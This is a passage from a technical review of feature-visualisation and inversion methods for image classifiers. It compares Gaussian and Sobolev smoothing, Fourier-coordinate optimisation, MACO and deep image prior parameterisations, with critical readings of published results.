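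Gaussian filtering of the image is only approximately equivalent to the quadratic penalty, though they also describe the two as equivalent. The penalty that matches a Gaussian filter weights the squared amplitude of a pattern with frequency $\omega$ in proportion to $e^{\sigma^2\omega^2/2} - 1$. For coarse patterns this is close to $\sigma^2\omega^2/2$, the weight in the quadratic penalty. For the finest vertical stripes and $\sigma = 1$, it is 138, while the quadratic weight is 4.9. *Feature Visualization* more accurately describes the filtering as a frequency-dependent penalty on each Fourier component.

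The Gaussian and Sobolev filters are related through diffusion, the process by which heat spreads. *Stochastic Preconditioning for Neural Field Optimization* (2025) notes that a Gaussian blur applies a heat flow. *Relations between regularization and diffusion filtering* (Scherzer and Weickert, 1998) explains that smoothing with a penalty amounts to a single large time step of diffusion, and that repeating it with small weights approximates the continuous process. One pass of the Sobolev filter with $\gamma = 0.5$ keeps 17 per cent of the finest stripes, while ten passes with $\gamma = 0.05$ keep 1.8 per cent, which is closer to the Gaussian's 0.7 per cent.

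With image filtering, the penalty has weight $\gamma/\tau$, so halving the step size $\tau$ doubles that weight. The step size therefore affects the final image as well as the speed.

Filtering the image is also more stable than adding the penalty's gradient to each step. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a plain gradient step on the penalty would multiply a one-pixel checkerboard by $1 - 8\gamma = -3$, so repeated steps would make it grow without limit. The filter multiplies it by $1/(1+8\gamma)$, or one fifth. Baust and colleagues call filtering schemes unconditionally stable. This is true of the smoothing, but the step on the data term can still overshoot.

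The combined scheme does more than take a different route to the same minimum. If both filters are Sobolev filters with the same $\gamma$, it comes to rest at a stationary point of

$$D(x) + \frac{\gamma}{2\tau}\|\nabla x\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{2\tau}\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

The last term penalises curvature. The update filter alone would not move the stationary points, but it adds this term when combined with the image filter, because the image filter then opposes a weakened gradient.

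Smoothing the gradient can also be equivalent to changing the data term. *Implicit Regularization Effects of the Sobolev Norms in Image Processing* considers linear features $Ax$, for which the gradient is $A^{\top}(Ax - \Phi_0)$ up to a constant factor. One can smooth this gradient, or smooth the mismatch $Ax - \Phi_0$ before applying $A^{\top}$. The second option is descent on a data term that gives less weight to fine-scale mismatches. The two options are identical if the smoothing filter commutes with $A^{\top}$. This holds for stride-1 convolutions away from the borders, but generally not for strided layers or rectifiers.

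### Early filters and a disputed attribution

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used a blur in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), a paper mainly about unrecognisable images that networks classify with high confidence. In one experiment they shrank all pixel values by 0.1 per cent at every step, applied a Gaussian blur of radius 0.3, and set the 20 per cent of pixels with the smallest values to zero. If the radius is a standard deviation in pixels, 100 such blurs are equivalent to one blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

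They then reduced the step size and blurred slightly more. They note that the new objective contained "far more regularization" because the shrinking and blurring do not depend on the step size. This matches the prediction from the weight $\gamma/\tau$. Many classes no longer reached 99 per cent confidence, but some of the images were clearer.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, turned this into a general scheme. They write each iteration as

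$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation, $\eta$ the step size and $r_\theta$ any operation that makes the image slightly more regular. They point out that this is more flexible than a penalty, because $r_\theta$ need not be a step down the gradient of any function. They tried four operations on a network nearly identical to AlexNet:

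- Decay multiplies the image by $1 - \theta$. Under a constant gradient $g$, the image settles at $\eta g(1-\theta)/\theta$, so this is the penalty on squared pixel values in another form.
- Gaussian blur, which they apply only every few steps to save time.
- Norm clipping sets a chosen percentage of the pixels to zero, starting with those whose colour vectors are shortest. These pixels turn into neutral background.
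- Contribution clipping does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation.

Measuring a pixel's contribution exactly means setting the pixel to zero and running the network again, which takes 51,529 runs per step for a 227 by 227 image. Yosinski and colleagues therefore estimate the contribution by multiplying each of the pixel's three colour values by its gradient, adding the products and taking the absolute value.

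The clipping operations are harder to classify as explicit or implicit than decay and blur are. Norm clipping finds the nearest image with a given share of zero pixels, so it restricts the images the search can reach. Contribution clipping depends on both the network and the image, so it can't be a penalty $R(x)$ on the image alone. It may make the picture easier to read, but it does so by erasing pixels that are unimportant under a linear approximation.

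Yosinski and colleagues drew 300 random combinations of settings and selected four after looking at the images. They used their favourite for most of their published images. It has a blur of width 1 every fourth step, a decay of only 0.01 per cent and no clipping. By the square-root rule, this blur is about as strong as one of width 0.5 at every step. Another of the four produces fine patterns with no blur, a decay of 30 per cent and a norm clipping of 20 per cent. Although the smoothing is local, some of the images contain structures more than 100 pixels long, such as whole beetles. Yosinski and colleagues take this as evidence that a classifier learns more about the overall shape of objects than earlier visualisations suggested.

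Yosinski and colleagues also offer what they call a tentative hypothesis about the cause of the noise, which would favour smoothing the gradient. In the first layer, the five edge detectors with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. To use both kinds of information, the second layer may need larger weights for the high-frequency detectors. Back-propagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would then exaggerate fine patterns. If this is right, a filter on the gradient corrects this imbalance, whereas a penalty on the image also discourages fine detail that the neuron responds to.

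The original descriptions indicate that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blurred the image, as did Audun Øygard, who published visualisations of the GoogLeNet network online in 2015. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe a blur "after every gradient step" that biases the search towards images with less fine detail. In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Øygard describes blurring between iterations as equivalent to a smoothness prior and calls the technique "pretty much the same" as the earlier one. *Feature Visualization*, however, credits Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune with blurring the image and Øygard with blurring the gradient. Baust and colleagues reverse these attributions, which would swap the two methods between the explicit and implicit columns.

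Øygard's code, which adds the gradient to the image and then blurs the image, supports the same conclusion. Øygard released it as auduno in *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, and based it on Google's DeepDream code with changes by Kyle McDonald. In one version, the width of the blur falls from 2.5 to 0.78 pixels over the first 190 steps while the nominal step size stays the same. If the gradient keeps roughly the same size, the effective penalty becomes about ten times weaker. This follows the same logic as the schedule for total variation.

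Baust and colleagues also list *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) under image filtering, although that post describes its prior only as requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. Apart from Øygard's method, the first on the timeline in *Feature Visualization* that clearly alters the gradient is Mordvintsev's 2016 DeepDream code, which evens out the gradient's strength across frequencies.

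Øygard's blur worked best on a fairly shallow network. In the last convolution of VGG-S, which has five convolutional layers, Øygard found recognisable patterns for many of the 512 channels and counted about 50 that detect dog features. Images from GoogLeNet and the deeper VGG-16 were harder to interpret. Øygard suggests that each layer discards details such as pose, and that a search back through many layers has to fill in these details independently at each one. The resulting details are inconsistent, and a local blur cannot correct this.

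Mike Tyka's *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) credits Øygard and McDonald with the idea of using filters as image regularisers, but replaces the Gaussian with a bilateral filter to preserve edges. This filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving less weight to those that are further away or differ more in colour. If the contrast scale is 0.1, for example, a neighbour that differs by 0.05 keeps 88 per cent of its weight, while one that differs by 1 keeps practically none. The filter can therefore smooth out faint noise without blurring strong edges.

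A strong checkerboard would also survive, because each pixel would average only with others of its own colour. The filter can remove only faint noise, which is a reason to apply it throughout the search instead of once at the end. Baust and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that the contrast scale must be tuned.

### Activation maximisation on three networks

Baust and colleagues first compared Gaussian and Sobolev filters in all three schemes by maximising the "king crab" score of VGG19. They ran 160 steps of size 5 with 11 × 11 pixel filters. To keep other regularisers from obscuring the comparison, they limited jitter to two pixels.

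The Sobolev filter gave sharper images with finer detail in every scheme. Update filtering produced only fine detail, while image filtering and the combined scheme produced both fine and coarse structures, as expected if repeated smoothing holds back fine patterns and lets coarse ones accumulate. The combined scheme also produced shapes resembling people holding the crab, who often appear in ImageNet's photographs of this class.

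The comparison between filters is not entirely fair. Baust and colleagues chose $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ so that all weights above 0.0001 just fitted into the same window. But a Sobolev filter has a sharp peak and long tails, so one that fits the window has only about half the variance of the matching Gaussian, or less. Some of the extra sharpness must therefore come from weaker smoothing, so a narrower Gaussian might have produced part of it.

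They repeated the experiment for the class "daisy" on VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The Sobolev filter was now 9 by 9 pixels. On all three networks, image filtering and the combined scheme again produced a wider range of scales than update filtering or total variation.

Baust and colleagues also tried enlarging the image in stages, by factors of 1.1 and 1.2, with random shifts of up to 30 per cent of its size. This brought no significant improvement, and they suggest that repeated smoothing had already achieved the same effect. The two newer networks gave somewhat less crisp and natural images with the older methods, which matches Øygard's experience with deeper networks. All of these are judgements by eye on two classes. The step size also differed, at 60 for ResNet50 and 5 for the other two networks,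 so the same image filter did not necessarily impose the same penalty on each.

### Reconstructions judged by a second network

Baust and colleagues ran a larger test for inversion. They picked one random photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, reconstructed it from a deep layer of VGG19, and classified the reconstruction with DenseNet121. They also ran the test with the two networks' roles swapped. Each reconstruction took 300 steps of size 20, without jitter or enlargement, and both filtering schemes used Sobolev filters of 11 by 11 pixels. "Top-5" counts a reconstruction as correct if the right class is among the classifying network's five highest scores.

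| Method | VGG19 inverted, DenseNet121 judges: top-1 | top-5 | DenseNet121 inverted, VGG19 judges: top-1 | top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 65.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Update filtering | 43.5% | 67.3% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Combined | 13.8% | 30.6% | 10.4% | 21.6% |

With 1,000 images, a score near 44 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so total variation and update filtering are effectively tied on VGG19. This supports Baust and colleagues' claim that, in practice, convolution with a Sobolev filter can replace total variation, which is harder to minimise.

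The combined scheme adds an image filter to update filtering. This addition cut the top-1 score by about 30 points in the VGG19 inversions but more than doubled it in the DenseNet121 inversions. Both effects are far larger than sampling error.

The reversal probably depends more on the strength of the regularisation than on its kind. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that strong penalties harm reconstructions from layers that retain detail but improve those from layers that have discarded it. For a 224-pixel image, the chosen VGG19 layer has 14 by 14 positions and the DenseNet121 layer only 7 by 7, so an image filter that erases useful detail for VGG19 may only suppress noise for DenseNet121. Baust and colleagues used one filter size throughout. Separating strength from kind would require varying the filter width within each scheme and comparing the best results.

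The table also can't show which network is easier to invert, because the inverted network, the layer and the network that classifies the reconstructions all change between the two directions. VGG19 might classify unusual images less accurately than DenseNet121. Both networks classify roughly 70 to 75 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, so even the best reconstructions lose much of the information needed for classification.

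Classifying an inverted image with a second network is a better test than using the inverted network, because noise that exploits one network often fails on another. But passing this test doesn't guarantee that the image looks natural. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to produce 1,000 images that fool GoogLeNet, and AlexNet gave 20.7 per cent of them the same label. In the reverse direction the figure was 17.3 per cent, and between two copies of one architecture trained from different random weights it averaged 64.4 per cent. These images were regular patterns evolved to get high class scores, so the rates may not carry over to inversion, but they are higher than every top-1 score in the DenseNet121 columns.

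Getting the right class is also a loose test of how closely a reconstruction matches the original image. An image of a different dog of the same breed would pass, and an accurate but blurred image of the original dog might fail.

Baust and colleagues also compared reconstructions from two layers of DenseNet121 by eye. Update filtering left many fine patterns, and its images became unclear at the deeper layer. Total variation kept some structure, and the combined scheme gave the smoothest and, in their view, most natural images. They made these pictures with 2,000 steps of size 1, whereas the test with 1,000 photographs used 300 steps of size 20. The combined scheme's penalty weight is inversely proportional to the step size, so the same filters imposed a penalty 20 times as strong as in that test.

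## Optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels

Smoothing the gradient slows the growth of fine patterns by filtering each step. One can also build the same bias into the variables by describing the image as a sum of striped wave patterns and optimising each pattern's strength and position instead of the pixels. *Feature Visualization* introduced this method, which Görgün and colleagues count among the most widely used. It came from Alexander Mordvintsev's discovery that evening out the gradient's strength across frequencies radically changed the images. Chris Olah then reinterpreted this as gradient descent in different coordinates.

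### From coefficients to an image

The method stores one complex number $z_f$ for each wave pattern in each of three colour channels. The size of the number gives the strength of the pattern, and its angle gives the phase, meaning the position of the stripes. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Multiply every coefficient by a fixed weight $w_f$ that falls as the frequency $f$ rises.
2. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the wave patterns and returns three grids of numbers.
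3. Mix the three numbers at each pixel with a fixed 3 by 3 matrix to obtain red, green and blue.
4. Run the network on the image and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.
5. Pass the gradient back through steps 3, 2 and 1, and update the coefficients.

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 iterations of Adam at a step size of 0.05, with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

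The weights make all coefficients of photographs equally large on average. The power of a pattern with frequency $f$ in photographs falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so its amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, and $w_f = 1/f$ is a suitable choice. This is undefined for the uniform pattern, which has frequency 0 and needs a finite weight of its own.

The goal is to find coordinates in which photographs are decorrelated and whitened, so that no coordinate helps to predict another linearly and all of them vary equally. Pixels are strongly correlated because neighbours usually have similar values. But the correlation between a pixel and its left neighbour is about the same everywhere in an image, so it acts as a convolution. The Fourier transform turns convolution into a separate multiplication for each coefficient, so the coefficients are uncorrelated. They are not fully independent, since an edge appears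 only where patterns of many frequencies line up.

The Fourier transform does not remove correlations between colours. A pixel with a high red value usually has high green and blue values too, because brightness varies more than hue. Olah and colleagues therefore measure the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the three colours in the training set and use a Cholesky decomposition to find a triangular matrix $L$ with $LL^{\top} = \Sigma$. This $L$ is the mixing matrix in step 3. By the chain rule, a plain gradient step then changes the colours of a pixel by $\Sigma$ times the original gradient. If each colour has variance 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, $\Sigma$ multiplies changes in brightness by 2.8 and changes in hue by 0.1, so the search adjusts brightness 28 times as fast as hue. This reduces the rainbow colours typical of pixel searches.

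### Why the minima stay where they are

For a single channel the image is $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, scaled so that it preserves lengths, and $\odot$ multiplies coefficient by coefficient. A plain gradient step on $z$ changes the image by

$$\Delta x = -\tau\, \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(w^2 \odot \mathcal{F}(\nabla E)\big).$$

Gradient descent on the weighted Fourier coefficients is preconditioned descent on the pixels, with a filter that multiplies the pattern of frequency $f$ by $w_f^2 = 1/f^2$. The Sobolev filter has the same shape when its constant $\gamma$ is very large. In an image 224 pixels wide, the Fourier weights slow the 112-cycle pattern by a factor of 12,544 relative to the 1-cycle pattern. If the features are linear and the search starts from zero, it ends at the image with the lowest quadratic smoothness penalty among those that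 match the target features exactly. The method therefore favours the same cloud-like images as that penalty.

Since every weight is positive and $L$ is invertible, each image corresponds to exactly one set of coefficients. The gradients with respect to the coefficients and the pixels are zero at the same images, so both searches have the same minima. Many implementations also pass the result through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so pixels can approach pure black or pure white but not reach them.

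The energy stays the same and only the direction of steepest descent changes, because that direction depends on how one measures the length of a step. *Feature Visualization* compares three measures. The usual $L^2$ measure gives the ordinary gradient. The $L^\infty$ measure counts only the largest change to any pixel, so the best step changes all pixels by the same magnitude, which strengthens high frequencies. The decorrelated measure weakens high frequencies.

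Adam weakens the effect of the weights. It moves all coefficients at about the same speed, so the weight applies only once, when the coefficients are converted to pixels. The 112-cycle pattern therefore changes about 112 times more slowly than the 1-cycle pattern, compared with 12,544 times more slowly under plain gradient descent. If all coefficients keep moving steadily, the image's power falls as $1/f^2$, as in a photograph.

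Without frequency weights, plain gradient steps on Fourier coefficients are identical to pixel steps of a different size, because the Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a constant factor. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) visualise three CNNs and a vision transformer with 1,000 steps in Fourier coordinates, which they state inherently suppress high-frequency artefacts. But their algorithm, as printed, takes plain gradient steps without frequency weights, so the coordinates alone cannot have this effect. If their images are cleaner than those from a pixel search, the reason must be the starting image, the random transformations or some detail missing from the printed algorithm.

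### Faster descent or different images?

If the minima stay where they are, the new coordinates might only help the search reach the same image sooner. They might also lead it to a different minimum, because stretching the space changes each minimum's basin of attraction, the region from which descent leads to it. *Feature Visualization* does not settle which happens, because its images were still improving after very long searches. The coordinates did seem to reduce fine noise, even without other regularisers. The images also looked much better and developed faster than those from a pixel search, although differences in settings make a fair comparison difficult.

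Neither observation shows whether the weights only delay the noise or lead the search to a different minimum. We would expect less noise after a fixed number of steps in either case, because with Adam, 2,560 steps move the finest pattern only about as far as 23 steps move the coarsest. A more direct test would continue optimising a finished image with plain pixel descent. The noise would come back only if the weights had merely delayed it.

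For activation maximisation, the two possibilities are hard to separate. Without a limit on contrast, the search may have no end point, so the image shows whatever has grown by the time the search stops, and the regularising effect of the Fourier coordinates depends on stopping in time. In feature inversion, the coordinates regularise because the speed at which each frequency changes affects which of the many matching images the search reaches.

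Fine patterns still appear in images from some newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used weighted Fourier coordinates to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs, while images from older networks such as LeNet and VGG did not. Fel and colleagues suggest that the weights no longer work for very deep models. This fits the view that the weights only slow the growth of fine patterns.

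### Working at several scales

Older methods favour coarse patterns by changing the image's resolution. According to the timeline in *Feature Visualization*, the 2015 *Inceptionism* post introduced multi-scale optimisation. Usually, the search optimises a small image, enlarges it by a fixed factor and continues at the new size. Each size is called an octave. A starting image 56 pixels wide can hold at most 28 cycles across its width, so the first stage produces only a coarse layout, and later stages add detail. The last stage allows any image, but it starts close to a coarse solution. Octaves can therefore change which minimum the search reaches without changing the minima of the full-size problem.

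Laplacian-pyramid normalisation, from Mordvintsev's 2016 DeepDream code, keeps the image at full size and splits the gradient into frequency bands. It repeatedly blurs the gradient and subtracts the result, so that each band covers a doubling of frequency. It then divides each band by its own overall strength and adds the bands back together. A fixed filter reduces the ratio between the strengths of the fine and coarse bands by a fixed factor, while normalisation always brings it to one. A $1/f^2$ spectrum also has equal energy in every band, because each doubling of frequency quadruples the number of patterns and quarters the power of each. Every step therefore has a roughly natural spectrum. *Feature Visualization* describes the method as an adaptive learning rate. Because the steps do not shrink with the gradient, the search cannot settle at a minimum unless the step size is also reduced.

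Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimise all scales at once. They write the image as

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big),$$

where $P_r$ is a small image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, $r$ runs from 1 to 224, and the function tanh keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. They use the formula with CLIP, the network that matches pictures to captions, and search for an image whose 512-number summary points in the same direction as that of a text prompt or reference photograph. The search takes 100 plain gradient steps of size 0.2, with random shifts, added noise and an average over three CLIP models.

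The results include recognisable volcanoes, city skylines and national flags. When the target is the summary of a photograph, the search recovers much of the layout and style, even though the summary contains about 300 times fewer numbers. In a comparison on one set of pictures, optimising pixels directly gives noise, adding the transformations and the three models gives some structure, and also adding the sum over resolutions gives a coherent picture. Fort and Whitaker report that neither the transformations nor the sum over resolutions is enough alone. They also report that one CLIP model is enough in place of three, though some models worked badly for no obvious reason.

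They acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the sum over resolutions prevents noise. Preconditioning explains at least part of it. The largest component alone can represent any allowed image, so the sum doesn't restrict which images are possible. But almost every component can represent a coarse pattern, while only the largest can represent the finest ones. Each pixel of a small component also sums the gradient over a large area, which for the single pixel of $P_1$ is the whole image. If the components include every whole-number resolution, as the notation suggests, then by a rough calculation a pattern with ten times the frequency changes about ten to twenty times more slowly.

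The power of Fort and Whitaker's images falls roughly as $1/f^2$, which they present as a sign that the method leads to natural images. But the formula alone would produce a similar slope if the gradient were equally strong at all frequencies, so the spectrum is weak evidence that CLIP contains knowledge of what photographs look like. The recognisable content is better evidence, because the formula contains no information about volcanoes or flags. But the images tended to include the prompt as written words, and Fort and Whitaker had to add a term that steers the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". A preference for coarse patterns can't correct this, since letters can be as large as any other shape.

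### Images for models of the brain

Two recent studies used Fourier coordinates to visualise models that predict activity in the human visual system. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) added a linear layer to Inception V3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, to predict brain-scan responses to film clips. They searched for images that maximise the predicted response of a brain region and showed these images to people in a scanner.

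For both people in the first test, four of five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and one region for the other. In a second test, images based on four people's data also worked on four other people, with significant differences in three regions. This is an unusually independent check, because noise that exploits quirks of Inception V3 has no obvious reason to excite a brain. But the study did not include a pixel search for comparison, so it does not show how much the Fourier coordinates contributed. It also does not test colour decorrelation, which Shinkle and Lescroart used only for images made for single points in the brain, and they did not show those images in the scanner.

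Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, visualised a larger model that predicts brain responses from the features of a video network. The images for successive early visual areas showed progressively larger and more organised patterns, and those for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. They used the same settings, including the regulariser, for every region, so these differences must come from the model.

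They also tested starting the search at low resolution. They first optimised only the coefficients that fit on a 64 by 64 grid, then moved to 128 and 256, instead of optimising all the coefficients of a 256-pixel image from the start. This works like octaves, except that the network always receives an image of the same size. They define selectivity as the predicted activation of the target region divided by the mean over the other regions. For the face area, it rose from 3.59 to 13.33. They explain that the search settles on a global structure before fine patterns become available, which suggests that the order in which frequencies are introduced affects which solution the search finds.

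The size of the gain is less certain. Predicted activations can be negative, so the mean over the other regions can be close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable. With a target activation of 0.34, for example, the two ratios correspond to means of about 0.095 and 0.026, a difference of only 0.07. In the main results, the image for the face area has an activation of 0.339 and the other six regions average about 0.006, which gives a ratio of 55. In greyscale, the three-stage search was not clearly better than using the 64 by 64 grid throughout, so Bladon and Bent chose the simpler version. Its coefficients never include frequencies above 32 cycles, which limits the images it can produce.

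Allowing colour brought adversarial texture back. With three free colour channels, a pink and teal high-frequency pattern covered the face, yet the activation of the face area was 0.343, almost the same as the 0.339 in greyscale, so activation does not distinguish the two images. The one photograph of a real face tested reached only 0.080, far below both. The colour channels were already decorrelated, so decorrelation did not prevent the texture. This is consistent with decorrelation being a change of coordinates, which slows the optimiser's progress towards unusual colours but leaves them all reachable.

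### Fixing the magnitudes

Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) goes further and removes images from the search. Fel and colleagues write each Fourier coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$. They set every magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs such as ImageNet, $r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$, and search only over the phases:

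$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[S\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the activation to maximise, and $\tau$ is a random transformation that crops the image and adds noise. Each gradient step changes the phases of the Fourier coefficients but keeps their magnitudes fixed. The search runs for 256 steps.

The constraint replaces two penalties. It stops fine patterns from growing beyond their usual strength, however long the search runs, which addresses the problem that Fel and colleagues found in the vision transformer. It also keeps the overall contrast constant, because the sum of the squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes. The search therefore needs no penalty on pixel range, and the activation has a maximum.

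But an image can satisfy the constraint and still look unnatural. Random phases with natural magnitudes give the cloud-like images described earlier, and every MACO search starts from such an image. The constraint also excludes almost every real photograph, because individual photographs differ from the average. A foggy field, for example, has less fine detail, and a brick wall has more. The constraint still allows adversarial patterns. With a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the frequencies from 56 to 112 cycles carry about 15 per cent of the energy, far more than an invisible adversarial change requires, and the search can arrange their phases freely.

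Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes with research on human vision. In a classic 1981 demonstration, Oppenheim and Lim combined the magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another, and the result looked like the picture that supplied the phases. The evidence about people is less uniform. Guyader and colleagues (2004), whom Fel and colleagues cite in support, describe rapid scene categorisation in their title as "an amplitude-based process".

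Networks may also differ from people in how much they rely on phase. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) repeated the swap on photographs and gave the results to two small image classifiers. The prediction matched the photograph that supplied the phases only about 14 per cent of the time. When Yıldırım swapped phases between the networks' internal features instead, the figure was 72 to 76 per cent. MACO fixes magnitudes in the pixels, where the evidence for phase is weak, so it cannot show when a network recognises a texture partly from the strength of certain patterns. However, the experiment does not prove that networks rely on pixel magnitudes, because a mixture of two photographs is an unusual input that may resemble neither.

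### How MACO scored

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with weighted Fourier coordinates and with a pixel search, using 500 class images from each of three networks. FlexiViT is a vision transformer that can divide the image into patches of different sizes. "Distance" measures how far an image is from the nearest real photograph of its class in the network's intermediate features. FID here uses the features of a separate network. Lower is better for both. "Transfer" is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, averaged over the six they tested.

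| Network | Method | Distance | FID | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 231 | 81% |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 250 | 40% |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 247 | – |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 242 | 64% |
| | Fourier | 1,817 | 258 | 40% |
| | Pixels | 1,920 | 269 | – |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 313 | 91% |
| | Fourier | 1,837 | 318 | 38% |
| | Pixels | 1,933 | 346 | – |

The transfer scores are the strongest result, since MACO did better with all six classifiers on all three networks. Its FID improved only slightly on the Fourier method's, by 2 to 8 per cent. However, the methods also used different random transformations (two kinds for MACO and ten for the others), so the table does not isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes.

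Their ablation on FlexiViT comes closer to doing so. It removes one component of MACO after another, starting with a transparency mask, which hides the parts of the image that the search changed least. The distances are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

| Version | Distance | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| Without the mask | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
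| Also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without transformations, MACO has a slightly better distance than the Fourier method and a slightly worse FID. Fixing the magnitudes therefore contributes little by itself, and most of the improvement appears only when it is combined with crops and noise. The class scores support this, since MACO without transformations excites the class neuron almost as strongly as the Fourier method does. Phases alone are thus enough to build patterns that excite the network without looking natural. Fel and colleagues point out that the most plausible images are not the ones that excite the neuron most.

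They also ran a study with 174 people. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and was asked which would excite a class neuron more. One group had no visualisations, and the others had images from the Fourier method, from MACO, or from MACO with the transparency mask. Compared with no visualisation, MACO's images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, or 2.0 with the mask. Compared with the Fourier images, the factors were 1.9 and 1.5. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no visualisation, and adding the mask to MACO made no significant difference.

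The difficulty of this task depends on which part of the photograph is covered. In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues covered the part whose removal left the neuron most active, which was often the background. Participants who saw no visualisation were right 83 per cent of the time, which left little room for one method to outperform another. For the main study, they covered another object or another part of the same object.

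### Later use and criticism of MACO

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods more cleanly by giving the Fourier method the same two transformations and the same optimiser as MACO. For all five networks, CLIP recognised more of the MACO images than the Fourier images, but by only 2 to 7 percentage points. DenseNet121 itself recognised 15.5 per cent of its Fourier images but only 9.2 per cent of its MACO images. These differences are much smaller than in the original benchmark, which suggests that part of MACO's advantage there came from the choice of transformations.

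Görgün and colleagues mainly criticise both methods for producing repetitive patterns and irrelevant features. ResNet-50 assigned a 16 per cent probability to "apiary" for a MACO image of a tiger, and 20 per cent to "coral reef" for an image of a Maltese dog. The average magnitudes describe how much detail an image has at each scale, not how many objects it contains, so they do little to prevent repetition. Görgün and colleagues also found MACO's images easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but ResNet-50 recognised only 2.1 per cent of them at the larger size, compared with 29.4 per cent at the smaller.

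That 29.4 per cent is hard to reconcile with the original transfer scores, in which other classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of the images from ResNetV2. The two studies used different versions of the network and different software, and neither tested the other's images.

Other researchers have adopted MACO as a tool. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* finds the six neurons that contribute most to a classifier's decision about a photograph, uses MACO to make an image that excites them together, and looks for captions that fit this image. It checks the images by measuring how often the classifier still makes the original prediction. The accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet-50 but 0.11 for a vision transformer.

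The transformer's accuracy rose to 0.99 when the neurons came from a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-encodes the features so that only a few are active at a time. Both cases used natural magnitudes, so the choice of target caused the earlier low accuracy, rather than the constraint. For ResNet-50, the same change lowered the accuracy to 0.83. The paper states that MACO keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. This claim is too strong because the cloud-like starting image has the same magnitudes.

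In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) use MACO for feature inversion, searching for an image whose features in the second-to-last layer are all zero. They want to use this image as a filler. Researchers often test whether a method has found the important pixels of a photograph by replacing those pixels with a filler, such as black or random noise, and measuring how far the class score falls. Picard and colleagues show that the choice of filler changes which method appears best. They want a filler that contains no information about any class but is not out of distribution for the network, and they report a better balance between these two requirements than existing fillers achieve. Several of the researchers also developed MACO.

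Natural magnitudes are useful in this application even if nobody looks at the image. However, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well. A classifier may rely on a spurious feature, such as a texture that happens to appear with a class in the training photographs, and an image may need an unnatural spectrum to show that feature clearly. Optimisation in weighted Fourier coordinates would reach such an image slowly, and MACO cannot reach it.

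## Untrained networks as image parameterisations

Fourier coordinates slow the growth of fine patterns because their designer chose small weights for high frequencies. An untrained convolutional network has a similar bias built into its layers, which Ulyanov and colleagues call the deep image prior. They use such a network to produce the image and optimise the network's weights instead of the pixels.

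### The method

The image is $x = f_\theta(z)$, where $f$ is the untrained network, $\theta$ its weights and $z$ a fixed input. The search solves

$$\min_\theta E(f_\theta(z)),$$

where $E$ can be either of the two energies, without a penalty. The input is a stack of 32 grids, each the size of the image, which hold random numbers between 0 and 0.1. The weights also start out random. In each iteration the untrained network produces an image, the network under study computes its features, and back-propagation carries the gradient through both networks to $\theta$. Adam then updates only $\theta$. Every new image needs a new search from random weights.

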